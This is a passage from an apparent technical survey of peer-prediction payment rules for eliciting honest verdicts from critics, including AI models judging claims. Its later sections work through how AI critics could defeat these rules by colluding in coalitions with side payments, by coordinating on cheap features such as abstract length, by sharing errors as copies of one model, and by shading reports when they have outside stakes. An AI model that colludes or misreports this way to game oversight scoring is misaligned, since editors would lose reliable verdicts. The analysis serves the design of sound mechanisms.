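where p is the share of flawed claims, and d and f are the rates at which each critic sees flaws in flawed claims and in sound ones. If only one claim in twenty is flawed, the 8 cents shrink to 2.4. If one in five is flawed but each critic catches only 30% of flaws, as the worst system in Litvak's comparison did, they shrink to 1.3.

The original theorem also does not cover those weaker critics. As Kong and Schoenebeck restate it, Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each critic is right at least half the time on every question, but a critic that catches 30% of flaws is right only 30% of the time on flawed claims. Shnayder and colleagues' shorter proof requires only that the critics' signals be positively correlated. By the formula, they are whenever each critic sees flaws more often in flawed claims than in sound ones.

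It is an equilibrium for all critics to read the claims and report honestly, but it is also an equilibrium for none of them to read. A critic whose peers never read can earn nothing by reading, because its reports are unrelated to theirs. Kong and Schoenebeck show that under payments of this kind each critic follows a threshold rule, reading only if it expects enough of the others to read honestly. In the example, with a multiplier of $7.50, a critic would need to believe that at least half its potential peers read the claims.

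### Correlated Agreement

With more than two verdicts, the agreement rule can fail even after the subtraction. Suppose the three verdicts from the previous section, "serious error", "minor error" and "sound", make up 5%, 25% and 70% of honest reports. A critic that found a minor error expects a peer to report a minor error 40% of the time and a serious one 10% of the time. A critic that found a serious error expects a peer to report a serious error 30% of the time and a minor one 50% of the time.

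Shnayder and colleagues analyse such cases with a matrix they call Delta. Each entry is the probability that the critics receive a given pair of signals, minus the probability of that pair if their signals were independent. With only "flawed" and "sound", the entries in the running example are +0.04 where the signals match (0.08 − 0.04 and 0.68 − 0.64) and −0.04 where they differ. With three verdicts the matrix is:

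| | B: serious | B: minor | B: sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: serious** | +0.0125 | +0.0125 | −0.025 |
| **A: minor** | +0.0125 | +0.0375 | −0.05 |
| **A: sound** | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.075 |

Honest critics paid for exact agreement earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.125. If both call every error minor, their pay also includes the two positive entries that pair "serious" with "minor", for a total of 0.15. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when the matrix is symmetric, paying for exact agreement favours honesty over all other joint strategies only if every off-diagonal entry is negative, meaning that when one critic sees a signal, the peer becomes less likely to see each of the others.

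They examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions, to learn how often this condition holds. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. When one grader gave two points out of five, a peer was more likely than usual to give three as well as two. Claims graded by the severity of their errors would probably behave the same way.

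Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two reports as a match whenever the matrix entry for that pair is positive, even if the reports differ. In the example, "serious" and "minor" match. The editor needs to know only the signs of the entries. With two verdicts, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

The proof is short. Each pair of signals adds its matrix entry to the average payment only if the critics' reports count as a match. When both critics report honestly, the payment includes every positive entry and no negative ones, so no other pair of strategies can earn a higher average payment. If one critic gives the same report whatever its signal, the payment includes either all of each column or none of it. Every column sums to zero, so the average payment is zero.

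That argument establishes what Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness: no joint strategy earns more than honesty, and any joint strategy in which a critic ignores its signal earns strictly less. Strong truthfulness requires honesty to earn strictly more than every other joint strategy, except those in which both critics permute the answers in the same way. The three-verdict example satisfies only the weaker property. Honest critics now earn 0.15, but so do critics that call every error minor. Critics no longer gain by blurring the distinction, but they lose nothing either, so the payments give them no incentive to tell an editor which errors are serious.

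A better table of scores cannot always fix this. If two signals have the same pattern of signs, as "serious" and "minor" do here, no table based on the signs alone makes the mechanism strongly truthful. Shnayder and colleagues show that for some distributions no table of any kind does, even when the designer knows every entry exactly. In the course data, the mechanism avoided such ties for about half the questions.

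An editor who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the questions into two halves and use the signs estimated from each half to score the other, so a critic's reports on a question don't affect the signs used to score it. Critics have little to gain by distorting the estimate, because the signs that come from honest reports already allow the largest possible payment. The number of questions needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, and quadrupling the number of questions halves what critics could gain by dishonesty.

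### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck derive these rules from their payment for mutual information. Garbling a signal cannot raise mutual information, a property called the data-processing inequality. Garbling means turning a signal into a report without further knowledge of the peer's signal, whether by lying, answering at random or mixing the two.

A proof can be outlined using two tables. One lists the true probability of each pair of signals, and the other lists the probability each pair would have if the critics were independent. A cell with entry u in the true table and v in the independent one contributes u × ln(u/v) to the mutual information.

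If critic A withholds half its objections, half of the "flawed" row moves into the "sound" row in both tables. Splitting a cell leaves the sum unchanged because each part keeps the same ratio of u to v. Merging two cells replaces their ratios with a weighted average, and because x ln x is convex, the merged cell contributes at most what the two contributed separately. Every garbling consists of such splits and merges, so none can raise the sum.

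In the example, withholding half of A's objections cuts the mutual information from 0.028 to 0.012 nats (natural-logarithm units). If A always says "sound", the two cells in each column merge, every ratio becomes 1, and the mutual information falls to zero.

Since the inequality holds for either critic's report, honesty maximises a critic's payment whatever the other critics do. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck also show that when an honest critic turns dishonest, no other critic's payment goes up. Relabelling leaves the information intact, and they prove that no rule can pay honesty strictly more than every relabelling unless the designer knows something about the prior.

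Other convex functions can replace the logarithm. One choice gives half the total absolute difference between the two tables, which is ½ × 4 × 0.04 = 0.08 in the running example and equals Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment to honest critics. Their payment can fall below this measure when a critic is dishonest. If critic B reports the opposite of what it sees, an honest A averages −8 cents and would do better to lie too, so although honesty is an equilibrium of their rule, it is not a dominant strategy.

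The editor sees only the critics' reports, not the underlying probabilities, and so must estimate mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck use the observed frequencies and prove their theorem for an infinite number of questions. In a small batch, chance coincidences inflate the estimate. Two critics that toss coins over 20 claims will show about 0.027 nats on average, nearly as much as honest critics share. For a fixed number of questions, no formula has an average equal to the true mutual information for every possible table of probabilities, so no correction removes this error exactly.

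### A measure that works on four claims

Kong's solution, in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), replaces mutual information with the determinant of the critics' joint table. With two possible verdicts, the determinant is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. In the running example it is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.04. If either critic always gives the same verdict, one row or column of the table is all zeros, so the determinant is zero.

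A critic's strategy can be written as a matrix of probabilities. Garbling multiplies the table's determinant by the determinant of this matrix, which always lies between −1 and 1. A critic that withholds half its objections has a strategy with determinant 0.5, so the table's determinant falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Only honest reporting and relabelling preserve its absolute value.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out the payment rule in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* and use it to score language models. The editor splits a batch of claims into two parts and, for each part, counts how often the critics gave each pair of verdicts. She computes the determinant of each table of counts and pays the product of the two determinants. Since the parts are separate samples of the same behaviour, the average payment is proportional to the squared determinant of the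 true table. Squaring makes honesty dominant. If critic B reports the opposite of what it sees, the determinant becomes −0.04, but its square is unchanged, and A still does best by being honest.

With two possible verdicts, four claims are enough, two in each part. But the payment for a batch this small is usually zero, because a part has a non-zero determinant only if each critic calls one of its claims "flawed" and the other "sound". In the example, honest critics receive +1 for 1.3% of batches, −1 for 0.6% and nothing for the rest, an average of 0.0064. To cover $1.20 of reading, the editor would have to multiply the payments by $187.50, and the critics would owe that amount on about one batch in 160. Chen and colleagues write that the payment is never negative, which is true of the average but not of single batches.

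With two possible verdicts, the determinant equals the +0.04 in the Delta matrix. Correlated Agreement gives a reward of twice that number, while the determinant rule gives a reward proportional to its square. Squaring protects against a peer that has swapped the answers, but it also makes a weak signal much weaker.

The determinant separates categories better than Correlated Agreement does. A critic that calls every error minor leaves the "serious" row of the table empty, so it earns zero on average instead of tying with honest critics. However, honest critics also earn very little. In the three-verdict example, the determinant of the honest table is about 0.0003, and honest critics average 3.5 millionths of a unit on the minimum batch of six claims.

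The 2019 paper also uses the measure to rank critics by the quality of their information. If critics err independently, the determinant in the example is p(1 − p) × (d_A − f_A) × (d_B − f_B). An editor who pairs several critics with the same peer therefore ranks them in the right order on average, however weak the peer is, but she needs large batches to see the ranking clearly.

### How few claims can suffice

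Two papers from 2026 show that a designer who wants these guarantees from a small batch of questions has almost no alternative to the determinant. For questions with two answers, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no rule works with three or fewer questions if it must pay independent critics zero on average and never reward garbling. With four or five questions, the squared determinant is the only measure that satisfies both conditions, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six, other measures also satisfy them.

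*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to any number of answers. The average payment from a fixed batch of questions is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the report pairs. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) had reduced the design problem to finding such polynomials that garbling cannot increase. Kong proves that if both critics choose among n answers, every polynomial with this property contains the squared determinant as a factor and needs at least 2n questions.

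The limit is stricter when critics use different scales. If one critic grades claims as "serious", "minor" or "sound" and the other says only "flawed" or "sound", no rule for a fixed number of questions can give the critic who uses three grades an average payment other than zero. An editor therefore cannot use such a rule to reward one critic for giving finer detail than the rest.

These results require honesty under every possible table of probabilities, and other rules become possible when that requirement is relaxed. Correlated Agreement needs only three claims because the editor already knows the signs. Kong also constructs a four-question payment that works for any number of answers, but it protects only against critics that relabel, answer blindly or mix the two. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) belongs to another line of work on impossibility, which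 by Kong's account places geometric conditions on particular families of distributions.

Aznag and colleagues take another approach, in which the number of questions isn't fixed in advance. Their payment measures how much one critic's report improves a forecast of the other's, scored by the quadratic rule. It uses fewer than three questions on average, though a single run may take many more. The payment works even when the critics choose from different numbers of possible answers, and any garbling that discards information about the peer strictly lowers it. For editors who prefer the determinant, they also derive the estimator with the least variance for any fixed batch size, which, unlike the original payment, doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

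The table shows what each measure gives in the running example, before scaling, when critic B is honest.

| Measure | A honest | A withholds half its objections | A always says "sound" | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement minus chance agreement** | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 3, if the critics' signals are positively correlated |
| **Mutual information** | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0 | Unlimited |
| **Squared determinant** | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0 | 4 |
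| **Improvement in quadratic score** | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 | Fewer than 3 on average, with no fixed number |

### One claim, with a third critic as predictor

Mutual information can also guide payments on a single claim, provided somebody supplies the probabilities. Schoenebeck and Yu divide the work among three critics. One is the source and another the target, and both report a verdict. The third, the predictor, forecasts the target's report twice, before and after learning the source's. The source then receives

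ln P(target's report | source's report) − ln P(target's report),

which is the improvement in the predictor's logarithmic score. Paying the predictor by the same score for both forecasts gives it a reason to forecast honestly. If the editor assigns the roles only after the verdicts are in, every critic has a reason to report as a source would.

In the example, the source earns ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.693, if both critics object, and ln(0.85/0.80), or 0.061, if neither does. It loses 0.288 if they disagree. A source that has seen a flaw has an expected score of 0.105 if it reports the flaw and −0.079 if it hides it.

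These are the payments of the 2005 method with the baseline subtracted, so honest critics again average 0.028. But a predictor can adjust to what the critics actually do, while the editor's table is fixed. If the critics always say "sound" and the predictor accounts for this, both forecasts are 100% and the source earns nothing. A predictor whose forecasts still assume honest critics would pay them 0.061, the amount that made silence profitable under the 2005 method.

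If the predictor has read the claim as carefully as the others, it already knows part of what the source can tell it, and the source's average score falls to 0.017. Likewise, Kong and Schoenebeck show that the Bayesian truth serum's information score equals the information a critic's answer shares with the whole crowd's answers, given what one other critic already knows. Replacing a single unreliable target with the crowd raises the average from 0.017 to 0.078.

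### What the proofs assume

The multi-task theorems require questions to be what Kong and Schoenebeck call a priori similar, meaning that each critic has the same prior and the same cost of effort for every question. Suppose half the claims come from a journal where 5% are flawed, and half from a generator where 95% are. Two honest critics average 12.5 cents each under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A critic that reads nothing, and says "flawed" whenever the claim came from the generator, averages 22.5 cents against an honest peer. The editor can prevent this by scoring the two sources separately, but only if she notices every such difference between claims.

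A critic must also use one strategy throughout, treating each claim according to its signal for that claim alone. This requirement can be justified if each critic receives the questions in its own random order, because switching strategies from one question to the next then earns the same on average as using the mixture of those strategies every time. Shnayder and colleagues prove this for rules of their type. The argument doesn't cover a critic that looks at its whole batch of signals before deciding what to report, as an AI critic that receives all the claims together easily could. Kong cites a 2026 result showing that, under the determinant rule, honesty remains a best reply even among such strategies, as long as the peers use one strategy throughout.

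The data-processing argument requires each critic's report to depend on its peer only through its own signal, so the critics cannot talk to each other before reporting. Their errors can be correlated. The Bayesian truth serum's proof and the running example use a stronger assumption, that signals are independent given the claim's true state. In the running example, the truth of the claim is therefore the only reason two critics agree more often than chance. An editor needs this stronger assumption to treat a high payment as a sign of accuracy, because these rules reward any relationship between two critics' signals, including a shared mistake.

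## Theory: how coordinated and correlated critics defeat the guarantees

The theorems so far describe a critic that decides alone whether to report what it saw, makes errors independent of its peers' errors, and cares only about its pay. AI critics may not fit this description. Some may be instances of one model, some may have learned their reporting habits from the same payments, and some may work for the author of the claim. Each of the five kinds of failure below violates a different assumption of the theorems.

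### Equilibria that pay as well as honesty, or better

Most of the theorems guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that critics will choose it. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) restate their earlier proof that any rule that collects only a two-way verdict, compares it with one peer's verdict and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which critics lie and earn more.

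Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, list every equilibrium of the 2005 method for questions with two answers and find between seven and nine. Which ones exist depends only on the critics' beliefs and the break-even point, the chance of a peer saying "flawed" at which both reports earn the same expected reward. In the running example, the break-even point is about 26% under the logarithmic rule, and there are seven equilibria: honesty, always "sound", always "flawed", and four in which critics randomise.

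In one of the four, critics that find nothing say "sound", and critics that see a flaw report it only about two-thirds of the time. When a critic has seen a flaw, the chance that a peer objects therefore falls from 40% to 26%. At 26%, objecting and saying "sound" give the critic the same expected score, so it has no reason to change its strategy. Each critic averages −0.390, compared with −0.473 under honest reporting. This would be harder for the editor to notice than silence, because the reports still carry information about the claims.

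Relabelling remains a problem even under the multi-task rules, which pay uninformative critics nothing. Suppose the critics in the example swap the two answers. Their reports then look the same as those of honest critics in a field where critics see flaws in 80% of claims. An editor who doesn't know which field she is in can't tell the two cases apart. Any rule that paid honesty more than relabelling in one field would pay it less in the other, so without outside knowledge she can at best pay the two equally.

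In practice, a little knowledge is enough to tell relabelling from truthful reporting. An editor who knows that most submissions are sound will notice critics that condemn four in five. The 2005 method includes such knowledge in its table, and in the example relabelling is not an equilibrium under it. It would be one only if the break-even point were between 60% and 85%. Relabelling is a more realistic worry with finer grades, because an editor may not know whether "serious" or "minor" errors should be more common.

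#### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium focal if it pays every critic strictly more than any other equilibrium does. They make honesty focal for a single question with two possible answers and a prior the editor knows. One answer must also be more common than the other, so that critics can't earn as much by all swapping the two.

The first step is to choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other informative equilibrium. For some priors, this rule simply pays a critic nothing for disagreeing with its peer, the full payment for matching on one answer, and a smaller payment for matching on the other. Critics that always give the better-paid answer still earn the maximum, so the editor fines a critic whenever all the *other* critics give the same report. A critic's own report can't affect its fine, so the fine leaves the set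 of equilibria unchanged and only makes the unanimous ones less attractive.

Honest critics are sometimes unanimous too, so they are sometimes fined. Put the payments on a scale from 0 to 1, let t be what honest critics earn before fines, and let ε be the chance that everyone else honestly reports the same thing. The fine must be larger than (1 − t)/(1 − ε), or silence still pays best. It must also be smaller than Δ/ε, where Δ is how much more honesty pays than the next-best informative equilibrium, or the fines on honest critics could cancel that advantage. Both conditions can hold only if ε is small, which requires many critics.

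In the running example, when critics are honest and there are three of them, the other two agree on 76% of claims. With thirty critics, the other 29 all agree on about 4%. Kong and colleagues work out a case in which the share of critics who see a given signal could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and find that at most thirty critics are enough to make honesty focal. With two critics, no choice of rule and fine can make honesty focal.

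Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how critics arrive at a strategy. Shnayder and colleagues cite a companion study that modelled learning with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Honesty was significantly more stable under rules that paid more for it than for other strategies. This supports using focal rules when critics learn from their payments, as trained models do.

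### Coalitions

An equilibrium does not protect against several critics changing their strategies together. This matters for the Bayesian truth serum, because its proof relies on a population so large that no single respondent can change the share of people giving each answer.

In the running example, when a claim is sound and all respondents are honest, 10% say "flawed", the pooled forecast for that answer is about 17%, and "flawed" scores −0.50. If 30% of the respondents instead jointly say "flawed", whatever they saw, and submit the same forecasts as before, the share of "flawed" rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 37%. The pooled forecast doesn't change, so "flawed" now scores +0.80, and the score for the correct answer, "sound", falls from +0.09 to −0.26.

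The colluders lose little from their inaccurate forecasts. With a weight of 1 on the prediction score, a member that saw no flaw loses 0.15 there and nets +0.66, against +0.08 when everybody is honest. Each member could avoid that loss by forecasting the 37% share of "flawed" answers it knows is coming. If all of them did, the pooled forecast would rise to 21% and the score for "flawed" would drop to +0.56, still well above the honest payoff. Because the payments sum to zero, the colluders' gains come from the honest respondents. A coalition of a tenth of the respondents is large enough to profit.

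#### Which coalitions a payment rule can resist

Jurca and Faltings classify collusion by whether all the critics collude or only some, whether they must all follow the same strategy or can take different roles, and whether they can pay one another. They consider only deterministic strategies and assume that critics outside the coalition report honestly. The table gives their results for questions with two answers and a known prior.

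| Who colludes | Different roles? | Side payments? | What a payment rule can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | No | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all critics do the same thing, given at least four critics |
| **All** | Yes | No | Other equilibria always exist, but none makes every critic better off than honesty |
| **All** | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| **Some** | No | No | Honesty was the only equilibrium for the colluders in every simulated case, though a proof is missing |
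| **Some** | Yes | No | Honesty can be the only equilibrium for the colluders if one critic stays honest |
| **Some** | Yes | Yes | Honesty can earn the coalition the most if one critic stays honest, often at a high price |

They leave out coalitions that can share money but can't assign roles, because side payments are mostly practical when one party controls all the colluding accounts, and that party can also give each account its own instructions.

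The rule in the top row of the table can reward near-agreement and refuse to reward unanimity because honest critics rarely stay unanimous for long. With four critics, the editor pays a critic if exactly two of the other three gave the same verdict as that critic. She also pays a token sum to a critic that dissents when the other three are unanimous. If all four always say "sound", each earns nothing and would gain by objecting, so this is no longer an equilibrium. Three critics are too few because the rule needs one mixed pattern of peer reports that favours "sound" and another that favours "flawed", and two peers can produce only one mixed pattern.

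In the running example, payments of $10.42 for "sound" and $15.97 for "flawed" give each honest critic exactly enough incentive to spend 30 cents on reading. An honest critic averages about $2.93 a claim, compared with $11.65 under the 2005 method with the logarithmic rule, and never owes money.

Critics that can take different roles can still defeat this rule. Suppose three always say "flawed" and the fourth always says "sound". Each of the three has exactly two peers that agree with it, so each collects $15.97 on every claim. The fourth gets the token sum and would get nothing by joining the others. No critic gains by changing its answer alone, even though none has read the claims. Jurca and Faltings prove that equilibria of this general kind exist under any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium.

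They can, however, make it unattractive. If the token sum goes to critics in a unanimous group, and not to a lone dissenter, the fourth critic prefers to join the other three. All four then earn almost nothing, far less than they would by reporting honestly. If even one of the four always reports honestly, the only equilibrium for the other three is to do the same.

#### Why nothing works if everyone colludes and shares the money

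Side payments undo this, because the three critics that say "flawed" collect $47.92 a claim between them and can compensate the fourth for saying "sound". If all four split the money equally, each gets $11.98, four times what honest critics earn, and avoids the cost of reading.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the rule. If nobody checks any claims, the total the editor pays out depends only on the reports. A coalition that controls every report can therefore submit the same highest-paying combination for every claim. The editor could lower the maximum payout, but honest critics would then earn less too.

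The guarantees also fail if critics talk after reading, even without side payments. Suppose that before filing its verdict, a critic learns how many of its peers will say "flawed". Given those same peer reports, a rule that rewards honesty must pay more for "flawed" if the critic saw a flaw and more for "sound" if it didn't. No payment rule based only on verdicts can do both. An editor therefore has to collect every verdict before any critic can see another's.

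Radanovic and Faltings have to exclude adversarial critics from their search for a usable tally because the search favours whichever tally produces the most disagreement. In the example, honest critics disagree on 24% of claims, but a group that answers by coin toss disagrees on half. A coalition could therefore steer the editor towards any tally by tossing coins whenever she tried it.

#### How many honest critics are enough

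A stronger goal is to make honesty each colluder's best strategy regardless of what the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings prove this impossible once more than half the critics collude, because the coalition can then choose its reports to offset any pattern the honest critics produce. In a group of four, the limit is two colluders. Experiments have planted one to three deceivers among four models, and those with three exceed this limit.

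Below the limit, the obstacle is cost. Across 5,000 randomly generated cases, resisting collusion cost almost nothing while colluders made up less than a third of the group, and the cost grew exponentially above that. For every group size tested, from five to twenty-five, more than 96% of cases had a rule that could resist a coalition of half the group.

Their most surprising result is that a single honest report is enough to give a party that controls all the other accounts a reason to report truthfully, because the editor can treat those accounts as one forecaster. Suppose a party runs two of the three critics in the example, and the two read the claim independently. If both object, the editor turns their reports into a 55% forecast that the honest third critic will object. If only one objects, the forecast is 30%, and if neither does, it is 12%. She scores the forecast with a proper scoring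 rule and splits the payment between the two accounts. The party does best by reporting exactly what its critics saw.

This requires the editor to know the table and how many accounts the party controls, and to have one critic she can rely on. Jurca and Faltings note that a rule built for one coalition size may not resist a smaller one, though they expect it to in practice. The payments grow steeply once the party controls more than half of the reports.

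### Copies of one model

Suppose the two critics are instances of one model and always see the same thing. Each is as accurate as before, and both report honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, they agree on every bonus claim, and they match on two different claims with the usual probability of 0.68. They therefore earn 1 − 0.68, or 32 cents a claim, four times the 8 cents that independent critics of the same accuracy earn.

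The copies violate the assumption that critics' errors are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. The theorems about honesty still hold, because a copy that sees a flaw knows that the other copy saw it too, so reporting it is still its best choice. But without independence, a second opinion may give the editor no new information. Over 100 claims, two independent critics both object to about eight, and fewer than one of those claims is sound. The copies both object to twenty, and eight of those are sound. An editor who treated the copies' objections as independent would put the chance of a flaw at 90% when it is 60%.

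Two perfect critics would also earn 32 cents, because they would both object to the twenty flawed claims and to nothing else, and the table of their joint reports would be identical to the copies' table. Therefore, no rule that uses only the two critics' verdicts can distinguish a pair that is always right from a pair that is always wrong together.

Payments can also fall when a critic improves. Suppose one of the copies learns to read claims perfectly while the other doesn't change. They now agree on 84 claims in 100, and the average payment falls from 32 cents to 16. Honest reporting protects the editor against a critic that hides its signal, but the rules don't reward accuracy when a shared mistake pays more. Training on these payments would push the improved model back towards the other copy's errors.

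This problem can arise even when the models are not identical. If two critics share a signal on a third of claims and err independently on the rest, they earn 16 cents, twice what independent critics earn. Language models from different developers make some of the same mistakes, so using critics from different developers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Correlated errors can also make the truth serum reward a wrong answer, even when nobody colludes. Suppose 30% of respondents run the same model, and that model misreads a sound claim. They all answer "flawed" and, as honest critics would, forecast that 40% of respondents will agree. The share of "flawed" answers is again 37%, as it was with the coalition in the previous example, but the pooled forecast rises only to 22%, so the wrong answer scores +0.54.

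An editor who knows which critics are copies can compare each with a critic of a different origin, or count all the copies as one critic. Jurca and Faltings's rule for one party with many accounts is similar, but it assumes that each account has its own signal. Two copies that always agree have only one signal between them, so the editor would have to rebuild her table. She also can't tell from verdicts alone which critics share an origin until she can compare those verdicts with the truth.

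### Features that anyone can see

Critics can agree perfectly without being copies of each other. If half of all papers had abstracts longer than 200 words, two critics could call those papers "flawed" and the rest "sound" without reading past the abstract. They would agree on every bonus claim, and their answers on two different claims would match half the time. They would earn 1 − 0.5, or 50 cents a claim, over six times the 8 cents for real scrutiny.

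Critics who coordinate on a feature of the paper can earn more than critics who judge every claim correctly. Coordinating on a feature present in a share m of papers earns 2m(1 − m), while two critics who are always right about claims earn 2f(1 − f), where f is the share of flawed claims. If one claim in five is flawed, the perfect critics earn 32 cents, so coordinating on any feature found in between 20% and 80% of papers pays more. Coordinating on a feature found in just one paper in twenty earns 9.5 cents, which is more than the imperfect critics in the example earn.

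The other multi-task measures offer no protection, as the table of unscaled rewards for the running example shows. Two perfect critics would earn the amounts in the column for copies.

| Measure | Independent critics | Copies | A feature in half of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement minus chance agreement** | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| **Mutual information** | 0.028 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Squared determinant** | 0.0016 | 0.0256 | 0.0625 |
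| **Improvement in quadratic score** | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which no garbling of a signal can raise a critic's pay, because the critic's signal now consists of both its conclusion about the claim and the length of the abstract. A one-word verdict has room for only one of these, so reporting either one garbles the full signal, and reporting the length preserves more of what the critics have in common. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the honest verdict is the only thing a critic learns about a claim.

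Critics do need to converge on the same feature. If one critic reads honestly and its peer reports the length of the abstract, neither earns anything, because length is unrelated to correctness. A critic that doesn't know which kind of peer it will face expects to earn more by reporting length than by reading once one peer in seven reports length, even if reading is free. With a multiplier of $7.50 and reading costs of 30 cents, the threshold falls to one in fourteen. A few critics that happen to find the same shortcut could therefore draw in the rest without communicating.

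Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to a 2016 paper by Gao and co-authors, who observed that critics may do better by coordinating on an unintended signal than by telling the truth. Gao and co-authors proposed checking a random fraction of reports against ground truth, which works because no convention about abstracts will match the verified answers.

The editor can remove the reward for some collusion without any checking. As with claims from different sources, she can score papers with a suspected feature separately from the rest, and critics who coordinate on that feature then earn nothing from it. But papers have countless features, and she has to guess the right one. A predictor, the third critic whose forecasts set the payments on a single claim, removes the need to guess if it has read the claim and knows the critics' convention. It then forecasts the target's verdict perfectly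 before learning the source's verdict, so the source can't improve the forecast and earns nothing.

The Bayesian truth serum has the same advantage without a separate predictor, because it collects forecasts for the claim being judged. If every respondent follows the convention and knows that the others do, the forecasts match the actual share of each answer exactly, and everyone scores zero. This protection disappears if only part of the population knows the convention. The honest majority then fails to forecast the extra "flawed" reports, and the group following the convention earns the reward for a surprisingly common answer, as the 30% coalition did.

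### A stake in the verdict

Every rule so far assumes that a critic's report affects its welfare only through its pay. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants to send it more business. Jurca and Faltings cite writers who posted false reviews on Amazon to sell their own books or hurt sales of a rival's. An AI critic could have a similar interest if its developer wrote the claim, or if its training rewarded it for getting claims accepted.

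Jurca and Faltings respond by requiring a margin: the editor sets the payments so that lying costs a critic at least as much as it could gain elsewhere. Under the 2005 method, with the multiplier of $8.18 that covers 30 cents of reading, a critic loses an average of $1.50 by hiding a flaw and $1.22 by inventing one, which is enough to deter a critic with a dollar at stake. Deterring a critic with $1,000 at stake in hiding a flaw would require a multiplier of about $5,500, and the worst penalty would exceed $10,000. The editor also has to know roughly how large the stakes are.

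Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, asks when such a margin exists. In this model, an AI agent may gain from a false report through later rewards, permissions or deployment. The designer also gives the agent a peer score based on how well its report predicts the other agents' reports, and chooses how large to make that score.

If a critic can hold only a finite number of different beliefs, and each one leads to a different prediction about its peers, then a large enough score deters every lie. The scale of the score must be at least the gain from a lie divided by the accuracy lost, for the lie where this ratio is highest. With a quadratic score, the accuracy lost is the squared distance between the honest prediction and the one the lie implies. For example, a critic that has seen a flaw predicts 40% "flawed" and 60% "sound" for its peer, while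 a false report of "sound" implies 15% and 85%. The squared distance is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so if the critic gains $1 by hiding the flaw, the scale must be at least $8.

#### Small shadings

The reply fails when reports can vary continuously. Suppose the critic states its probability that the claim is flawed, and the editor converts this into a forecast of the peer's verdict. Each percentage point of understatement moves the forecast by half a point. A critic that understates its probability by h loses 0.5 × h² of its score, multiplied by the scale. If it would gain a dollar for moving from certainty of a flaw to certainty of soundness, and proportionally less for smaller moves, it gains h dollars. For small enough h, the gain is larger than the loss, because h shrinks more slowly than h². Tian proves that no finite scale of a quadratic peer score can eliminate such a gain by itself.

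In this example, the critic does best to shade its report by one divided by the scale in dollars. At a scale of $8 it understates its probability by 12.5 points, so a critic that believes 60% reports 47.5%. At $80 it understates by 1.25 points. The editor can make the shading as small as she likes if she pays enough. If both reports and beliefs come in whole percentages, a finite scale can again remove the shading entirely, but it takes $200 for each dollar at stake, compared with $8 for a plain verdict. An editor worried about outside stakes therefore has a reason to prefer coarse reports, although they give her less information.

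Small misreports matter more when the editor applies a cut-off. If she rejects claims that a critic rates at 50% or higher, a critic that believes 51% can reverse the decision by reporting 49%. At a scale of $80, this costs the critic less than two cents.

Tian's positive result also requires that the score not change how the agent is treated later or reveal anything that affects its later choices. An editor who sends more work to high-scoring critics violates this condition, because a high score then brings the critic an outside gain.

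### Which failures need agreement

Relabelling, shared silence, coalitions and conventions about abstracts all require critics to adopt a joint strategy, either by agreement or because training leads them to it. An editor can make agreement harder by keeping critics apart, drawing their peers at random and collecting all verdicts at once, but these measures don't stop critics that learned the same strategy during training.

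Copies of the same critic can give correlated reports without coordinating, and each may be sincere. The same can happen when critics mistake an easy-to-spot signal for evidence, for example by taking clumsy prose as a sign of a faulty proof. A critic with a stake in the verdict also acts alone, but its report is not sincere.

| Failure | Assumption it breaks | Needs agreement? | Available reply |
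|---|---|---|---|
| **Several equilibria** | Critics settle on the honest equilibrium | Yes, or shared training | Make honesty pay the most, and use rough knowledge of the flaw rate against relabelling |
| **Coalitions** | Critics change strategy one at a time | Yes | Keep at least one honest critic outside the coalition |
| **Copies** | Errors are independent once the truth is fixed | No, and every critic can be sincere | Compare critics of different origins, and count copies as one critic |
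| **Cheap signals** | The honest verdict is all that a critic learns about a claim | Yes, unless critics sincerely mistake the feature for evidence | Score claims with and without the feature separately, or check some reports |
| **Outside stakes** | Pay is the critic's only interest | No, but the critic is insincere | Ask for coarse reports and pay enough to outweigh the stake |

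## Experiments and surveys with people

Researchers can prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but they need experiments to find out whether people choose it. Some experimenters know the right answers and can count the lies. Others ask about private conduct or opinions and have to assume which way a more honest answer would lean, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Which equilibrium people choose

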